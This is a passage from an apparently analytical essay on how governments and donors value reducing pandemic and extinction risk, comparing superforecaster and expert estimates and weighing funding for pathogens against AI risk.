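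Suppose the US government will pay $4 million to prevent one American death, and Americans face the same risk as everyone else. On the superforecasters' figures, reducing the danger from pathogens by a tenth would then be worth about $33 billion per decade to the United States alone. Leaving out deaths from extinction lowers this only to $31 billion. On the biorisk experts' figures, the same reduction would be worth about $220 billion per decade, or $49 billion without the extinction deaths. So giving pandemics zero existential risk can remove most of the estimated value of preventing them and still leave enough to justify a large programme.

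But an agency could easily misuse a zero here. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 3%, an estimate of existential risk, as a minimum for the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 5 billion people. Replacing the 3% with zero would lower the risk per person from 1.03% to 0.86%, which would be correct only if no engineered pandemic could kill 5 billion people. An analyst who expects huge pandemics to leave survivors should enter zero for existential risk but a positive number in this calculation.

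They also object to basing government policy on the value of future generations. Many people do not think it would be an enormous moral loss if future people never existed, and those who do may ask too much of people alive today. If extinction would destroy 10¹⁶ years of life, the rough figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, then lowering its probability by one in a billion would save an expected 10 million life-years. A government that accepted this reasoning would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this.

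Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on concern for the far future. For pandemics, this is plausible where the same respirators and sensors help against both mild and extreme outbreaks. It is less plausible for refuges, which they call "pure longtermist goods" because refuges do little for people alive today. They think governments should pay for refuges if enough citizens want them, and that people who care about the far future should try to persuade others.

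### The case for concentrating on extinction

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, takes a different view of where extra money should go, arguing that the worst biological catastrophes are both disproportionately bad and disproportionately neglected. Governments already have strong reasons to prepare for the next influenza pandemic, so a donor who adds to that effort may achieve less than one who pays for work that no health ministry will fund.

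People can also think extinction is uniquely bad without counting trillions of future lives. Some would see it as a betrayal of everything earlier generations built, and others would care whether humanity continues. They might want their government to spend more on preventing extinction than present deaths alone could justify, so support for this spending doesn't have to come only from people who give the far future equal weight.

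A more technical argument favours concentrating on the largest extinction risk. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which one hazard has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing extinction and the next has a 1 in 10 billion chance. Cutting the larger risk by a tenth does far more good than halving all the others. In the superforecasters' forecasts, the gap between AI and pathogens is similar but smaller. Reducing AI's extinction risk by a tenth would remove 0.038 percentage points, about three times as much as eliminating the risk from pathogens. In the specialists' forecasts, the same reduction would remove 0.3 points, while eliminating the risk from pathogens would remove about 1 point.

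This reasoning depends on how reliable the estimates are. Rethink Priorities built a computer model to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Reducing existential risk had by far the highest expected value in the long term under parameters that its researchers found plausible. But that value came mostly from rare simulations in which humanity survived for a very long time and spread quickly through space. With 150,000 simulations, the average still swung between positive and negative, partly because some projects might accidentally cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. The researchers needed billions of simulations to get a stable average.

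Beckstead's argument about failed recoveries is another reason not to consider only extinction. If he is right, measures that prevent mass death short of extinction also protect humanity's long-term future, and the two budgets should be more similar.

Uncertainty about which forecasters are right has a similar effect. Suppose a donor cares only about extinction and, like Clancy, gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right and the specialists 25%. The average extinction risk is then about 1.04% for AI and 0.26% for pathogens, so the ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk falls from 32 to about 4. Work on pathogens would be the better choice for this donor if a dollar cut pathogen risk by more than four times the percentage it would cut AI risk. To leave pathogens out altogether, the donor would have to be almost certain that the biorisk experts are wrong.
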